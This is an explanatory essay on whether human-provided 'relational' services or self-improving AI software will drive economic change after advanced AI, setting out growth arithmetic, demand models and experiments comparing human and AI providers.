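# Human exchange or self-improving software: what will drive economic change after advanced AI

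## The two claims and the economics they rest on

Economists and AI researchers disagree about how advanced AI would affect economic growth, jobs and the things people buy. Some economists expect gradual change. They think much of the economy consists of people serving, hiring and bargaining with other people, and much of the rest involves growing, digging, building and moving physical things, none of which speeds up just because software does. Other researchers expect AI to take over the work of improving AI software, and think the resulting burst of progress could spread to the rest of the economy within years. US output per person has grown about 2% a year for more than a century. The question is whether that rate stays near 2%, doubles, or rises tenfold.

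### Human exchange and self-improving software

Economists who make the strongest case for human exchange start by assuming highly capable AI. In *What will be scarce?*, a 2026 essay for the newsletter Ghosts of Electricity, Alex Imas, director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind and a professor at the University of Chicago, supposes that machines can replicate human production of ordinary commodities. Imas argues that commodity prices would then fall and buyers would spend much of the savings on things whose value depends on the person providing them, such as nursing, teaching or a hand-stitched suit. Imas calls these relational goods, and the part of the economy that makes them the relational sector. By Imas's count, nearly 50 million Americans already work in education, care, hospitality and similar services. Imas acknowledges that workers as a group may still end up with a smaller share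 of national income, and that the argument fits rich countries better than poor ones that live by selling commodities to them.

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, makes an argument about speed rather than about what people will buy. In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (2025), Cowen argues that a large part of the American economy already consists of inefficient, governmental or subsidised sectors that will not adopt AI quickly or use it well. Marginal Revolution's post *The Economist on the speed of AI take-off* (2025) includes his further point that as AI gets stronger, weaknesses elsewhere matter more, including those in energy, regulation, data and human intelligence. Physical production is another constraint, because even a brilliant design for a power station can't be built without steel, cranes and a permit. Cowen estimates that such bottlenecks will limit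 AI to raising growth from about 2% to about 2.5%, according to the summary of his keynote in New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026).

The case for self-improving software goes back at least to the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine could design still better machines and so bring about an "intelligence explosion". Its modern form is narrower because it concerns software alone. Better algorithms for training and running AI models achieve the same ability with less computing power. By one simple measure, the computation needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. If AI systems did the research behind such gains, each improvement would let a company run more, or more capable, AI researchers on the chips it already owned, and those researchers would find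 the next improvement. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argue that this loop could outpace the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. They think progress could be so fast because nobody would have to build a chip factory first.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, define the idea more strictly. Almost any technology contributes something to its own improvement, so they reserve the term self-sustaining acceleration for AI progress that keeps speeding up while outside inputs, such as human researchers and training compute, stay fixed. They also separate narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise output across the economy. An AI could become very good at optimising code but be of little use to a hospital. Even if AI can improve itself,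 the software claim therefore needs a separate argument that better AI would make the economy grow faster.

Tamay Besiroglu argued in a 2023 debate with the economist Matt Clancy that AI could speed up economic growth by expanding the workforce. Any number of people can use the same idea at once, so a larger workforce, which finds more ideas, makes everyone more productive. Besiroglu thinks the main limit on growth is that human populations grow slowly. If AI can stand in for human workers, the effective workforce can grow as fast as companies can buy chips. In *The Great Inflection?*, Clancy and Besiroglu agreed to call growth "explosive" if it ran at ten times the past century's rate or more for at least a decade, but they disagreed about how likely that was.

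### Three meanings of "dominate"

When people on both sides talk about what will "dominate" or "drive" the economy, they can mean three things: the activity that takes the largest share of spending and jobs, the input that limits how fast the whole economy grows, or the technology that causes the change. These meanings are easy to confuse, and the history of American farming helps to separate them.

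About 40% of American workers farmed in 1900, and fewer than 2% do today. Machines caused most of that change. Americans ate more but spent a smaller part of their income on food, because it became cheap and there is only so much anyone can eat. Workers moved to factories and later to offices, shops and hospitals, and spending shifted the same way. Someone in 1900 could have correctly foreseen the importance of the combine harvester and still been wrong to predict that agriculture would dominate employment in the coming century.

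The limit on growth also moved. In 1900, doubling every farm worker's output while holding the amount of food constant would have freed a fifth of the American workforce for other work. Today it would free less than 1%. As farming improved, further improvements in it could add less to total output, and growth came to depend on whatever was still slow to improve. The central argument of *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, is that growth may be constrained by whatever is "essential and yet hard to improve". Even a small input can be the constraint. For example, a shortage of transformers can hold up a whole industry even if they make up a tiny share of its spending.

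Imas's claim is about shares of the economy, Cowen's is mostly about limits on growth, and Eth and Davidson's is about a cause of change, so much of what they say is compatible. AI software could cause most of the economic change of the next thirty years while most people earn their living in care, teaching and hospitality, and while the supply of electricity limits how fast that change happens. The main conflict is over the limit on growth, since Cowen's 2.5% and Besiroglu's explosive growth cannot both be right about the same economy in the same decade.

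Farming shows how the three meanings differ, but it is less useful for predicting the effects of advanced AI, because people who left farming found work that no machine of the time could do. Besiroglu replies to arguments from past automation that earlier machines each took over a small part of production and required costly changes around them, whereas an AI able to do everything a person can would take over many tasks at once.

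### The economic vocabulary

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of everything a country produces for final use in a year. The flour in a loaf of bread isn't counted separately, since the price of the bread already includes it. A restaurant dinner counts in full, while the same dinner cooked at home adds only the price of the groceries. Economists remove inflation from GDP before they measure growth.

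All of that output ends up as somebody's income. The labour share is the part that goes to people for their work, and the rest goes to the owners of machines, buildings, land and companies. In a 2026 conversation with Imas and the economist Philip Trammell, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put the labour share at about 60% over a very long period. If a $5 coffee were typical of the economy, about $3 of it would go to workers, including the barista, the roaster, the lorry driver and the people who picked the beans. Trammell said that even in the highly automated American computer and electronics industry, owners of capital receive only about half of the value once the whole supply chain is counted. A good that needed no human labour anywhere in its supply chain would be new.

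Elasticity measures how strongly one quantity responds to another, as the percentage change in the first when the second changes by 1%. If the price of a good falls by 10% and people buy 20% more of it, total spending on the good rises by 8%, and demand is elastic. If they buy only 1% more, spending falls by about 9%, and demand is inelastic. Demand for British coal was elastic in the nineteenth century. Demand for insulin is inelastic, because a diabetic needs a certain dose and has no use for more. Income elasticity measures how demand responds to the buyer's income instead of the price. When it is above 1, as it tends to be for restaurant meals, the good takes a growing share of spending as people get richer. For food as a whole it is below 1, which partly explains what happened to farms.

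Two inputs are substitutes if one can easily replace the other, as butter and margarine can in most kitchens, and complements if each is of little use without the other. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is below 1 for complements. When inputs are complements, improving only one of them has a limited effect. If a trip takes an hour in the air and an hour in airports, a plane a hundred times faster cuts the flight to 36 seconds and the trip from 120 minutes to a little under 61, but no plane can get it below 60. Clancy used an assembly line to make the same point about research. If machines finish half the tasks instantly and the other half take as long as before, new technology arrives no sooner. If the displaced researchers help with the remaining tasks, the pace only doubles. Besiroglu answered that output would still climb steeply if machines could do something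 like three quarters of the tasks, because companies could add so many digital workers. Much of the dispute over growth is about how large a share of tasks machines can't do and how much the rest of the economy depends on those tasks.

Cost disease, which economists associate with William Baumol, is the rise in the relative price of work that does not become more productive while other work does. Suppose a factory worker makes one television a day and a carer looks after four patients a day, for the same wage. If factory output per worker rises tenfold and factory wages rise with it, the care home has to match those wages or lose its staff. A carer's day of work, which used to cost as much as one television, now costs as much as ten, even though the carer still looks after four patients. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* applies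 this to household budgets, arguing that cheap televisions and food are poor substitutes for healthcare and education, so those services take a larger share of people's income and weigh on overall growth. Cowen sees the mechanism as a reason to expect slow growth, since the sluggish sectors keep getting bigger, while Imas uses it to argue that those sectors are where the jobs will be.

### What a growth rate amounts to

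Few people can judge a compound growth rate by eye, so Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, recommend first deciding how many times richer a country will be in 15 years and then working out the rate. If *m* is that multiple and *g* the annual growth rate, then (1 + *g*)¹⁵ = *m*. A country that becomes twice as rich in 15 years grows 4.7% a year, and one that becomes ten times as rich grows 16.6% a year.

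| Annual growth | Size of economy after 15 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |
| 2.5% | 1.4 times | 2.1 times |
| 4.7% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 16.6% | 10 times | 100 times |
| 20% | 15 times | 237 times |

Over 15 years, growth of 2% a year would make a country about a third richer, while 4.7% would make it about twice as rich. Moll and Imas regard 4 to 5% as a reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years, and they call that massive. Clancy noted that 20% a year for a decade would produce about 90 years of ordinary progress.

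When growth starts slowly, it must be faster later for the economy to reach the same size. If the economy grows 2% a year for the first five years, it must grow 6.1% a year for the next ten to double by year 15, or nearly 25% a year to grow tenfold.

### What AI can do in December 2026

The AI that both arguments assume is closer than it was when Clancy and Besiroglu debated. In November 2026 Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, tested Anthropic's new model, Claude Fable 5.2, and judged in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that it almost matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks one can do with a computer. It worked out how to control a small keyboard that had no public instructions and wrote six games for it on the first try. It also produced an economics paper that Mollick rated above the usual work of second-year doctoral students, though the paper ran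 to 182 pages and was not publishable as it stood. The faults were mostly of taste and judgement, and the model did not notice them until Mollick complained. Measurements inside organisations are similarly uneven. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks alone, up from 23% in March, but only 25% when the task is writing the code that serves models to users. Hong, Burnham and Bye's *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026) tested models on the work of staff at the research group Epoch AI and found that the leading models met about two thirds of the grading criteria. In a later round that included Fable 5.2, none of six models reached the standard Epoch sets for an employee, according to Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). Physical skill is improving from a lower base. Fable 5.2 scored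 64.9% on a test with a simulated two-armed robot, up from its predecessor's 27.6%, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. Mollick's comparison leaves out physical work and dealings with other people, and therefore, as Mollick says, most actual jobs.

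## Goods and services in which the human provider is part of the value

Many jobs consist largely of dealing with other people, but customers do not necessarily want a person to do them. A company may staff its telephone lines only because its software is poor. Imas's argument covers a narrower set of jobs and depends on why buyers choose a human provider.

### The definition and a test for it

A good is relational if buyers value the fact that a person provided it. For example, a barber and a robot might give haircuts that look exactly the same. If a customer who knows which is which would pay $30 for the barber's and $22 for the robot's, the barber's involvement is worth $8 to that customer, and the haircut is relational. For a customer who would pay $22 for either, the haircut is a commodity, so whether a good is relational depends on the buyer.

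The $8 premium does not guarantee the barber a living. If the robot charges $2, the barber can charge no more than $10 before the customer is better off with the robot. Preference alone keeps a person in work only where the premium is larger than the gap in price, and cheap machines can make that gap very wide.

A person may also keep a job for reasons other than buyers' preference for a human. Machines may not be able to do the work yet, as with plumbing in an old house. The law may require a person, as it commonly does for prescribing drugs. Or buyers may be unable to check a machine's work, and so pay for someone they can question and hold responsible. Machines will eventually be able to do the plumbing, legislators can change the law, and a long record of good results may persuade people to trust a machine they can't check. Only the preference for a person is certain to survive any gain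 in capability, because buyers who have it are not asking for a better result. They may change their minds for other reasons, such as getting used to machines.

Imas compares people with horses. A horse was an input to transport, and travellers cared only about getting there, so the car could replace it completely. People differ from horses in this respect only if replacing them lowers the value of what the customer gets. Imas told Patel that the relational story fails if this effect is too weak or holds in too few jobs. Horses have almost vanished from haulage but still work in racing and riding schools, where the customers want a horse.

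### Six hard cases

Chess is a clear case of people preferring a human provider. Computers have beaten the best human players since the 1990s, and a phone can now outplay the world champion, yet fans still follow tournaments between people. Technical limits, legal restrictions and doubts about the quality of computer play cannot explain this preference. But it applies to little besides the contest itself, since players who want to know the best move use a computer.

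A singer's fans also want a particular person. In *Someday we will all be artists*, Imas describes hearing the band Geese for the first time and almost immediately looking up where its name and samples came from. Imas doubts that anyone would pay $6,500 to hear an AI perform an album as good as Taylor Swift's *Midnights*. But a strong preference for human singers can still support very few of them, because one recording can serve millions of listeners.

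It is less clear what the buyer of a bespoke suit is paying for. Ghosts of Electricity borrows the example of an Armani suit from the critic Dave Hickey. Since nobody buys the suit to keep warmer and machines could copy its look, Imas concludes that its value comes from the tailor's involvement. But the buyer might equally be paying for the label, or for owning something few others have. If they would pay just as much for a one-off Armani suit sewn by a robot, the suit is exclusive but not relational. Portrait painting shows how easily demand for a product can be mistaken for demand for human involvement. Imas finds the history of photography reassuring because painting flourished after the camera arrived, but also notes that many portrait painters lost their livelihoods when clients switched to cheaper photographs. Those clients had mostly wanted a likeness, which a photograph could give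 them.

Imas points out that doctors fill in insurance forms and call pharmaceutical companies as well as talking to patients. AI could take over everything except delivering the diagnosis and supporting the patient. If patients would pay more to have a person do that part, Imas would count the job as relational, but fewer doctors might still be needed. If a doctor spends 12 minutes of each hour with patients and AI takes over the other 48, that doctor can see five times as many people. Most doctors would then not be needed unless patients wanted far more of a doctor's time.

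Evidence on doctors also tends not to separate people's reasons for wanting a human one. *Large Language Model-Enabled Medical Consultation in China* reports an experiment in which 1,034 members of the public and 826 health professionals chose between hypothetical consultations. Both groups disliked chatbots working alone. The public preferred AI advice that a clinician had reviewed, and liked seeing a physician in person most. They may have wanted a human presence, or they may have thought the chatbot would get the diagnosis wrong. To separate these reasons, researchers have to vary the AI's competence and see whether the preference remains. In *AI as Doctors*, Chan and Cutler (2026) registered a survey that comes closer to doing this. It asks people to put prices on AI and human doctors while varying the attributes of both, including whether the doctor is the patient's regular one.

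Therapy by text is harder to classify when clients cannot tell the therapist from an AI. By the definition, it is still relational if clients would pay less on learning that the therapist was an AI. But they have to trust that the therapist is human. A dishonest company could sell AI therapy at the human price, and clients who suspect this may stop paying extra even for a real therapist. The market for human therapy by text can therefore collapse even if clients still prefer a human. Art has the same problem. Columbia Business School describes research in which people generally could not tell lesser-known works by artists such as Gauguin and Warhol from AI imitations, even when they felt strongly that they could.

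Imas opens the essay with the example of baristas. Starbucks spent several years automating coffee-making and cutting staff, then decided this was a mistake and began hiring more baristas per store. Its chief executive, Brian Niccol, credited handwritten notes on cups, ceramic cups and "the return of great seats" with persuading more customers to stay. Willemyns's *At least you're likable* repeats the story as a sign that customers want humans to serve them.

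The Starbucks story is weak anecdotal evidence that customers value human baristas. The company changed the cups, seats and staffing together, and comfortable seats are not a relational good. Extra staff also shorten queues, which faster machines could do too. The explanation comes from an executive defending a change of strategy, and it covers how long customers stayed, not what they would pay for a barista. Starbucks could learn more by changing only the number of baristas in some stores and comparing their sales with those of similar stores.

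### What people pay for exclusivity

The experiments that Imas relies on most measure how much people value having something that others can't have. In *Superiority Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion*, Imas and Madarász (2023) offered 118 participants a custom T-shirt that they could not easily get elsewhere. Each participant wrote down the most they would pay, then bought the shirt at a randomly drawn price if that price was below their figure, so nobody gained by exaggerating or understating it. In some sessions the experimenter first rolled a die to bar some people from buying. The median offer among those who remained was $5, against $2.50 in sessions where everyone could buy.

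Two further experiments help to explain the increase. In auctions with 274 people, random exclusion raised bids by 78 cents, when the average bid was $1.41. Excluding the people who least wanted the shirt had a much smaller effect. The researchers then offered 446 people online a print of a painting and varied how many others might lose the chance to buy it. When participants knew that those others wanted the print at least as much as they did, their average offer rose from $3.67 when one person might miss out to $4.35 when three might. When the others wanted it less, the offers did not rise. People seem to have been paying to have something that others wanted and could not get.

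In the last experiment, with 100 people and the same kind of print, barring 40% of them raised the median offer from $4 to $6. Imas's essay describes this as nearly doubling, but that fits only the 53% of participants who valued exclusion at all, whose median offer rose from $5 to $9. None of the four experiments compared human makers with machines, so the results apply equally to a limited edition from a fully automated factory.

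Imas and Graelin Mandel made that comparison with art prints. Participants bid real money for a print, and the researchers varied whether a person or an AI had made it and whether there was one copy or many (500, in the version Imas described to Patel). By the essay's figures, being the only copy added 44% to the value of a human-made print and 21% to that of an AI-made one. Imas thinks people regard anything AI has made as reproducible, however few copies exist. But he told Patel that the number of copies made "no difference" to the AI print, which is hard to reconcile with the essay's 21%. Neither account gives the number of participants, so readers can't judge how precise the figures are.

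Taken at face value, the result suggests that buyers value a human artist partly because they see the work as unique, and that artists lose much of that advantage when they sell in bulk, as most people who make things for a living have to.

Imas extends the argument to nurses, teachers and therapists, whose attention, warmth and presence seem to be part of what people are buying. That is plausible, but the experiment with prints is poor evidence for it. Patients do not usually value a nurse more because other patients have none. Teaching is more like the prints, since parents may value a selective school partly because it turns other children away, but that would be just as true of a selective school with AI teachers. The experiment could also understate the value of people in care, because a print's maker is absent when the buyer enjoys it, whereas a nurse is with the patient. Participants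 were also spending a few dollars of their own, while insurers and governments pay for much of the world's nursing and schooling and may not share the preferences of the people receiving them.

Imas wants an experiment that asks people what they would pay for a fully automated service, and then what they would pay if a person did one of the tasks. Imas told Patel that economists lack this data across jobs, so they cannot yet list which jobs are relational.

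### When the buyer knows a machine made it

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *Creative destruction*, came closer to a direct test, though with computer games. They recruited 1,025 Americans. Some designed small games by instructing an AI coding agent, and others, including 180 who worked in creative industries, did the same as professionals. An AI also designed games alone, from a single prompt and without being able to test them. Consumers then stated how much they would pay, up to a dollar, to play each game for at least a minute instead of a plain version, and some of them learned who had designed it.

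In the first of the three studies, consumers offered an average of 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for those of the human designers. The professionals did better than the amateurs but worse than the AI. Both groups had expected to beat it, the professionals by 17 cents. Labeling the games as human or AI work made almost no difference. Across the studies, consumers valued the AI's games 6.8 cents more than the human ones without labels and 6.0 cents more with them, and the 0.8-cent difference is well within chance. Telling consumers that their money would go to the human designer did not help the human games either. Consumers who saw no labels could not tell the games apart, giving the AI's a 59.3% chance of being human work and the others 58.2%.

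These results count against two common hopes, that people have better taste than AI and that buyers will pay extra for human involvement. The evidence against the second is weaker. An AI had written the code for every game, so the human contribution was a few instructions, which buyers who care about craftsmanship may not have thought worth a premium. Each game also lasted about a minute and came from a stranger, which makes it close to a commodity, the kind of product where Imas would expect people to lose. Conlon and Schwardmann think the results may not extend to star musicians or authors, and that familiarity between maker and buyer might bring out a preference that a label does not.

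*The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (2026) reports that people rated creative writing lower and thought it less authentic when they believed that an AI had written it or helped to write it. Several attempts to remove this penalty failed. *AI Bias for Creative Writing* (Abel and Johnson, 2025) gave 654 people a short story labelled as the work of either a person or an AI, and also found lower ratings under the AI label. But the label made no difference to how long people spent reading the story or how much money or work they would give to finish it. This is a reason to discount surveys in which people only say that they prefer human work when predicting what they will buy.

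### Care, advice and companionship

In three studies with 1,951 participants, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people to recall an emotional experience and choose whether to discuss it with an AI or with another participant. Between 63% and 76% chose the AI, although emotional support ought to be one of the services least vulnerable to replacement by AI. On average, participants expected a person to be more supportive, but also more judgemental.

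In two of the studies, the researchers then randomly assigned each participant a partner for a five-minute text conversation, regardless of the participant's choice. People who had wanted the AI and got it rated the conversation as more empathetic and more enjoyable than people who talked to a human did. Those who had wanted a human and got the AI mostly rated it no better than a human partner. A language model scored the AI's replies as equally empathetic in both cases, so the difference in ratings came from the participants. Earlier experiments had often found that AI gave better support than people, but in most of them the participants did not know who was replying and could not choose.

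These preferences changed quickly. After five minutes of conversation, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI next time, against 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. Talking to a human also moved people towards humans, including many who had first asked for the AI. In a separate 28-day study with OpenAI, 981 people talked to ChatGPT every day, and their preferences moved towards AI and away from humans when the conversations were about personal matters. These results cast doubt on the idea that a preference for human company will protect jobs indefinitely, because even if it survives improvements in the machines, it may fade among people who use them every day.

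The human in these experiments was an anonymous stranger instructed to be supportive, not a trained therapist or an old friend. When participants in the 28-day study were asked about talking to "a human", without specifying a stranger, more of them preferred the human at the start. These results are therefore worse news for paid listeners whom clients barely know than for a therapist they have seen for ten years.

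Choosing a free AI is also different from being willing to pay for one. In the survey behind *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), the median respondent would pay $8.99 a month for AI help at work, $5 for help with physical health and only $2 for mental health and emotional support. People might offer so little for emotional support because they want it from a human, or because they expect to get it free from a chatbot.

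Embarrassment may explain some of the reluctance. Ash, Capozza and Galletta, in *Demand for Conversational AI*, asked 1,989 Americans about using AI for administrative help, studying, wellness, friendship and romance. Interest was highest in the practical uses and lowest in romance. Making the product free raised interest sharply for practical uses but less for companionship, which the researchers attributed to what using an AI companion would signal about a person. Respondents also thought other people were more interested than they were, especially in the uses they liked least. If people avoid AI companions mainly because of how it would look, they could become less reluctant as more of their friends admit to having one.

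## Whether richer buyers will spend more on human services

A chess fan may much prefer watching humans to watching computers and still spend very little on it. Relational goods can employ a large part of the workforce only if buyers spend a large part of their income on them. Imas expects this to happen. In this argument, AI makes commodities cheaper, which raises real incomes because the same pay buys more. As their real incomes rise, people spend a larger share on relational goods, and workers would then move into producing those goods, much as they left farming when spending shifted to other things.

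The claim is about rich countries, where rising incomes can pay for the shift, not about labour's share of national income. Imas adds in the Ghosts of Electricity essay that much of those rising incomes may also go to land, energy and compute.

### A household with $100 to spend

Suppose a household spends $80 on machine-made goods and $20 on human services, and AI then cuts the price of the machine-made goods by 90%. The household can buy the same goods for $8, which leaves it $72. If it spends half of that on human services, their share of its budget rises from 20% to 56%. If it spends all $72 on new machine-made goods, the share stays at 20%. Human services become the majority of its spending only if they get more than $30 of the $72, or about 42%.

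The household also has to keep enough of its income. It now needs $28 to buy everything it bought before, so it is better off as long as AI does not cut its income by more than 72%. A family that loses its only wage is not richer, however cheap televisions become. Imas's argument therefore assumes that enough of the gains reach ordinary buyers through wages, dividends or government payments.

Nor does each extra dollar turn into an equal amount of work. If cost disease doubles the price of an hour of human service, the household's $56 buys 40% more hours than its old $20 did, not 180% more. Part of the money also goes to landlords and shareholders. In the United States, arts, entertainment and recreation take 1.1% of GDP, but wages in that sector come to less than 0.6%, according to Trammell, in *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*

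### Price effects and income effects

Spending can move towards human services through a price effect and an income effect. The price effect occurs when machine-made goods get cheaper but cannot easily replace human services. People then buy somewhat more of the goods but spend less on them in total. The income effect works even if relative prices stay the same. A family whose income doubles doesn't eat twice as much bread, but it may start paying for piano lessons.

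Many growth models leave out the income effect, because they assume that a household with twice the income buys exactly twice as much of everything. Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri (2020), in *Structural Change with Long-run Income and Price Effects*, built a model that includes both effects and in which the income effect does not fade as people get richer. Imas relies on it. Applied to the household above, its formula is

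*H*/*M* = *k* × *P*^(1 − σ) × *C*^((1 − σ)(ε − 1))

Here *H* and *M* are the household's spending on human services and machine-made goods, *P* is the price of human services relative to machine-made goods, *C* is real consumption, and *k* is a constant reflecting taste. The elasticity of substitution between human services and machine-made goods is σ. The parameter ε measures how strongly rising consumption tilts spending towards human services, with no tilt when ε is 1.

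Comin and colleagues estimated σ and ε from about 61,000 survey observations of American household spending between 1999 and 2010. For services relative to manufactured goods, they found a σ of 0.26 and an ε of 1.65. At those values, doubling real consumption at constant prices raises *H*/*M* by 40%, and doubling the relative price of services raises it by 67%.

A 90% fall in machine prices makes human services ten times as expensive relative to machine-made goods. If human services behaved like services in general, the price effect alone would raise their share of the household's spending from 20% to 58%, and the income effect would bring it to 69%. With Comin and colleagues' estimates from 39 countries, a σ of 0.57 and an ε of 1.17, the share would be 43%. The model therefore gives human services either a clear majority or a large minority of spending, depending on how easily people substitute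 between them and machine-made goods.

Imas presents the income effect as the main force, with cost disease reinforcing it. In this calculation the price effect from cost disease is larger, because relative prices change tenfold while real consumption rises much less. That makes the forecast more fragile, since the price effect favours human services only while σ stays below 1, meaning that machine-made goods remain poor substitutes for them.

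### What the past shows

Imas stresses the income effect because of findings by Comin and colleagues, who used their formula to explain how employment moved between farming, manufacturing and services in 39 countries, over an average of 42 years each. Changes in relative prices alone account for 27% of the movement between manufacturing and services that the model predicts within countries, which leaves at least 73% to rising incomes. Imas gives the figure as over 75%. For movement between farming and manufacturing, incomes account for 98%.

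The split between income and price effects is more even in rich countries, where Imas expects the argument to hold best. In the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, price changes alone account for 36% of the movement between manufacturing and services. Timo Boppart, an economist who studied the United States with a different model, had found that incomes and prices mattered about equally. Comin and colleagues attribute part of the difference to Boppart's assumption that demand for services becomes less sensitive to price as the economy grows.

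Even where the income effect dominates, it shifts spending slowly. For the average American household in the survey, Comin and colleagues estimate an income elasticity of 0.37 for food eaten at home, 0.83 for manufactured goods and 1.20 for services. A household that spends 20% of its budget on services with an elasticity of 1.20 would spend about 23% on them after its real income doubled. The elasticity is also lower in richer countries. The cross-country estimates put it at 1.29 in Tanzania in 2000 and 1.04 in the Netherlands. At the Dutch figure, doubling income would raise a 20% share to less than 21%. The elasticity is lower there partly because elasticities weighted by spending must average 1, so a category that already fills most of the budget cannot grow much faster than the budget. Relational goods are a smaller category and could have a higher elasticity, but Imas told Patel that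 economists lack the demand data to say. Foerster, Hornstein and colleagues (2025) expect the long-run shift between American sectors to continue for two more decades at a slower pace.

Comin and colleagues count rent, utilities and television subscriptions as services, along with healthcare and restaurant meals. By their definition, a household that pays for a bigger flat and more streaming channels is spending more on services, though it has bought hardly anything whose value depends on a person. Their work is good evidence that richer people buy a different mix of things, but much weaker evidence that they buy more human involvement.

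Imas adds evidence on what richer households buy today. In the 2022 American expenditure survey, the top fifth of households by income spent about 4.3 times as much in total as the bottom fifth, and the gap was much wider for dining out, entertainment and education. In *The Race Between Preferences and Technology*, Joachim Hubmer matched consumer spending with the labour used along each product's supply chain and found that richer households spent a larger share of their budgets on labour-intensive goods and services.

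Hubmer's result is closer to what Imas's argument needs, but it measures how much labour goes into a product, not whether the buyer cares who does the work. A fitted kitchen takes more labour than a flat-pack one, but most people who buy it would be happy for a robot to install it. Struck and Velic (2019) explain labour's lasting share of income without any taste for human providers. In their model, buyers keep moving to higher-quality goods, and capital good enough to make them is always scarce. If that is why the rich buy labour-intensive things, AI that can make the better products would also take away the jobs.

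Hubmer's data also show that the labour share fell over recent decades, even though Americans grew richer and wealthier buyers favoured labour-intensive goods. It fell because companies kept finding new uses for machines, hence the "race" in the paper's title. Imas accepts this but argues that labour's total share can fall while human services grow. Trammell takes the fall as a sign that the same will happen in human services.

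### An earlier assessment

In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) judged it "very unlikely" that a preference for human providers would stop AI from causing explosive growth. They supposed that people would value 5 to 10% of today's tasks only if a human did them, that AI did everything else in unlimited quantities, and that displaced workers moved into the human tasks. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.7, which they thought realistic, output would still rise between a thousandfold and ten thousandfold. Even if a quarter of tasks needed a human and the elasticity were only a third, output would rise eightfold.

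Their calculation is about the limit on growth and is compatible with Imas's claim about shares. With an elasticity below 1, the price of anything in unlimited supply falls faster than people increase their purchases of it, so in this model nearly all spending ends up on the few tasks that only humans can do. The economy could be thousands of times larger, with most spending going to people serving other people.

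Erdil and Besiroglu added a historical reason to doubt that a preference for human work will hold back growth. World output has grown by three to four orders of magnitude since the Industrial Revolution, much of it through automation, so the same prediction made then would have been wrong.

### New things for machines to make

Trammell's objection is that Imas's reasoning holds the list of available goods fixed. Trammell begins by granting how strong the case for human services would be if the list really were fixed, and describes a buyer whose satisfaction is

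*u* = *N*(1 − e^(−*K*/*N*)) + (1 − e^(−*L*))

where *K* is the quantity of machine-made goods and *L* the quantity of human services. *N* is the most satisfaction that machine-made goods could ever give, however many the buyer had. Human services can never add more than 1, so this buyer cares about them only mildly. But there is a fixed number of people to provide them, while machines can make more machines. The price of each good follows the value of one more unit of it, and the value of one more unit of *K* collapses once *K* is well above *N*.

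New inventions raise *N*. Anyone with enough horses would prefer a first car to another horse, and no number of horses can do what a car does. The table shows the share of spending that goes to human services when *L* stays at 1.

| Machine-made goods (*K*) | No new goods (*N* stays at 10) | New goods keep pace (*N* equals *K*) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9% | 9% |
| 50 | 52% | 2% |
| 100 | 99% | 1% |

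The buyer's taste for human services is the same in both columns, which differ only in whether anyone invents new things for the machines to make.

Trammell illustrates this with an imaginary economist in Mongolia in the year 1000. People there spent their income on horses, cheese and yurts, and very few sang for a living. The economist could have reasoned that herders would get better at producing horses and cheese until everyone had enough of both, and that people would then spend nearly all their money on songs. After a thousand years of growth, the share of income that people spend on singers is still close to zero. People instead bought cars, telephones and antibiotics, which the economist could not have included in the calculation.

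The market for soft drinks shows the same thing on a smaller scale. Coca-Cola Original fell from over 50% of American soda sales in 1940 to under 20%, because competitors kept inventing other drinks. This happened even though the Coca-Cola Company can limit how much Coke it sells, which ought to help Coke keep its price as other drinks become plentiful. Trammell thinks products in fixed supply usually lose buyers to new alternatives in this way. Once a product becomes expensive, somebody finds it worthwhile to develop an alternative, even if it tempts only some of the buyers.

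People pay a little extra for champagne from Champagne, but other drinks have still taken customers from it. Human labour has so far been the main exception to this kind of substitution, because nothing else could do what human minds and hands do. Trammell doubts whether the appeal of a human worker will protect labour once something else can.

Limited time further weakens demand for human services. A buyer has to be present for a concert or a conversation and can't spend that time on something else. As the alternatives improve, choosing human company means giving up more enjoyment, even if the company is free. Trammell expects that people who prefer a driverless taxi would not take a human-driven one even if it were free. The same applies to meals, since someone who eats a robot cook's better dinner can't eat a second one to support a human cook.

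Human services could also multiply. Imas mentions experience designers and certifiers who vouch that a person made something, and notes that six in ten of today's jobs did not exist in 1940. Trammell answers that new human services are limited to what humans can do, while very capable machines could make a practically unlimited range of things. Unspoilt beaches, historical objects, and anything people buy to beat a rival, such as lawyers or weapons, may also stay scarce and take a share of spending.

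This also limits what we can infer from the spending of today's rich. Imas points out that billionaires buy handmade clothes and art by named artists, and employ people to cook for them. But they can choose only from the goods available in 2026. In a comment under Imas's essay, Trammell compares relying on their spending to predicting how much an American with an income of $40,000 now spends on human attention by looking at someone in medieval England with forty times the average income, who could not buy a car or a film. Patel adds that the very rich consume only a little of what they own. Mark Zuckerberg hires martial arts instructors, but most of his wealth stays in Meta, which spends on data centres.

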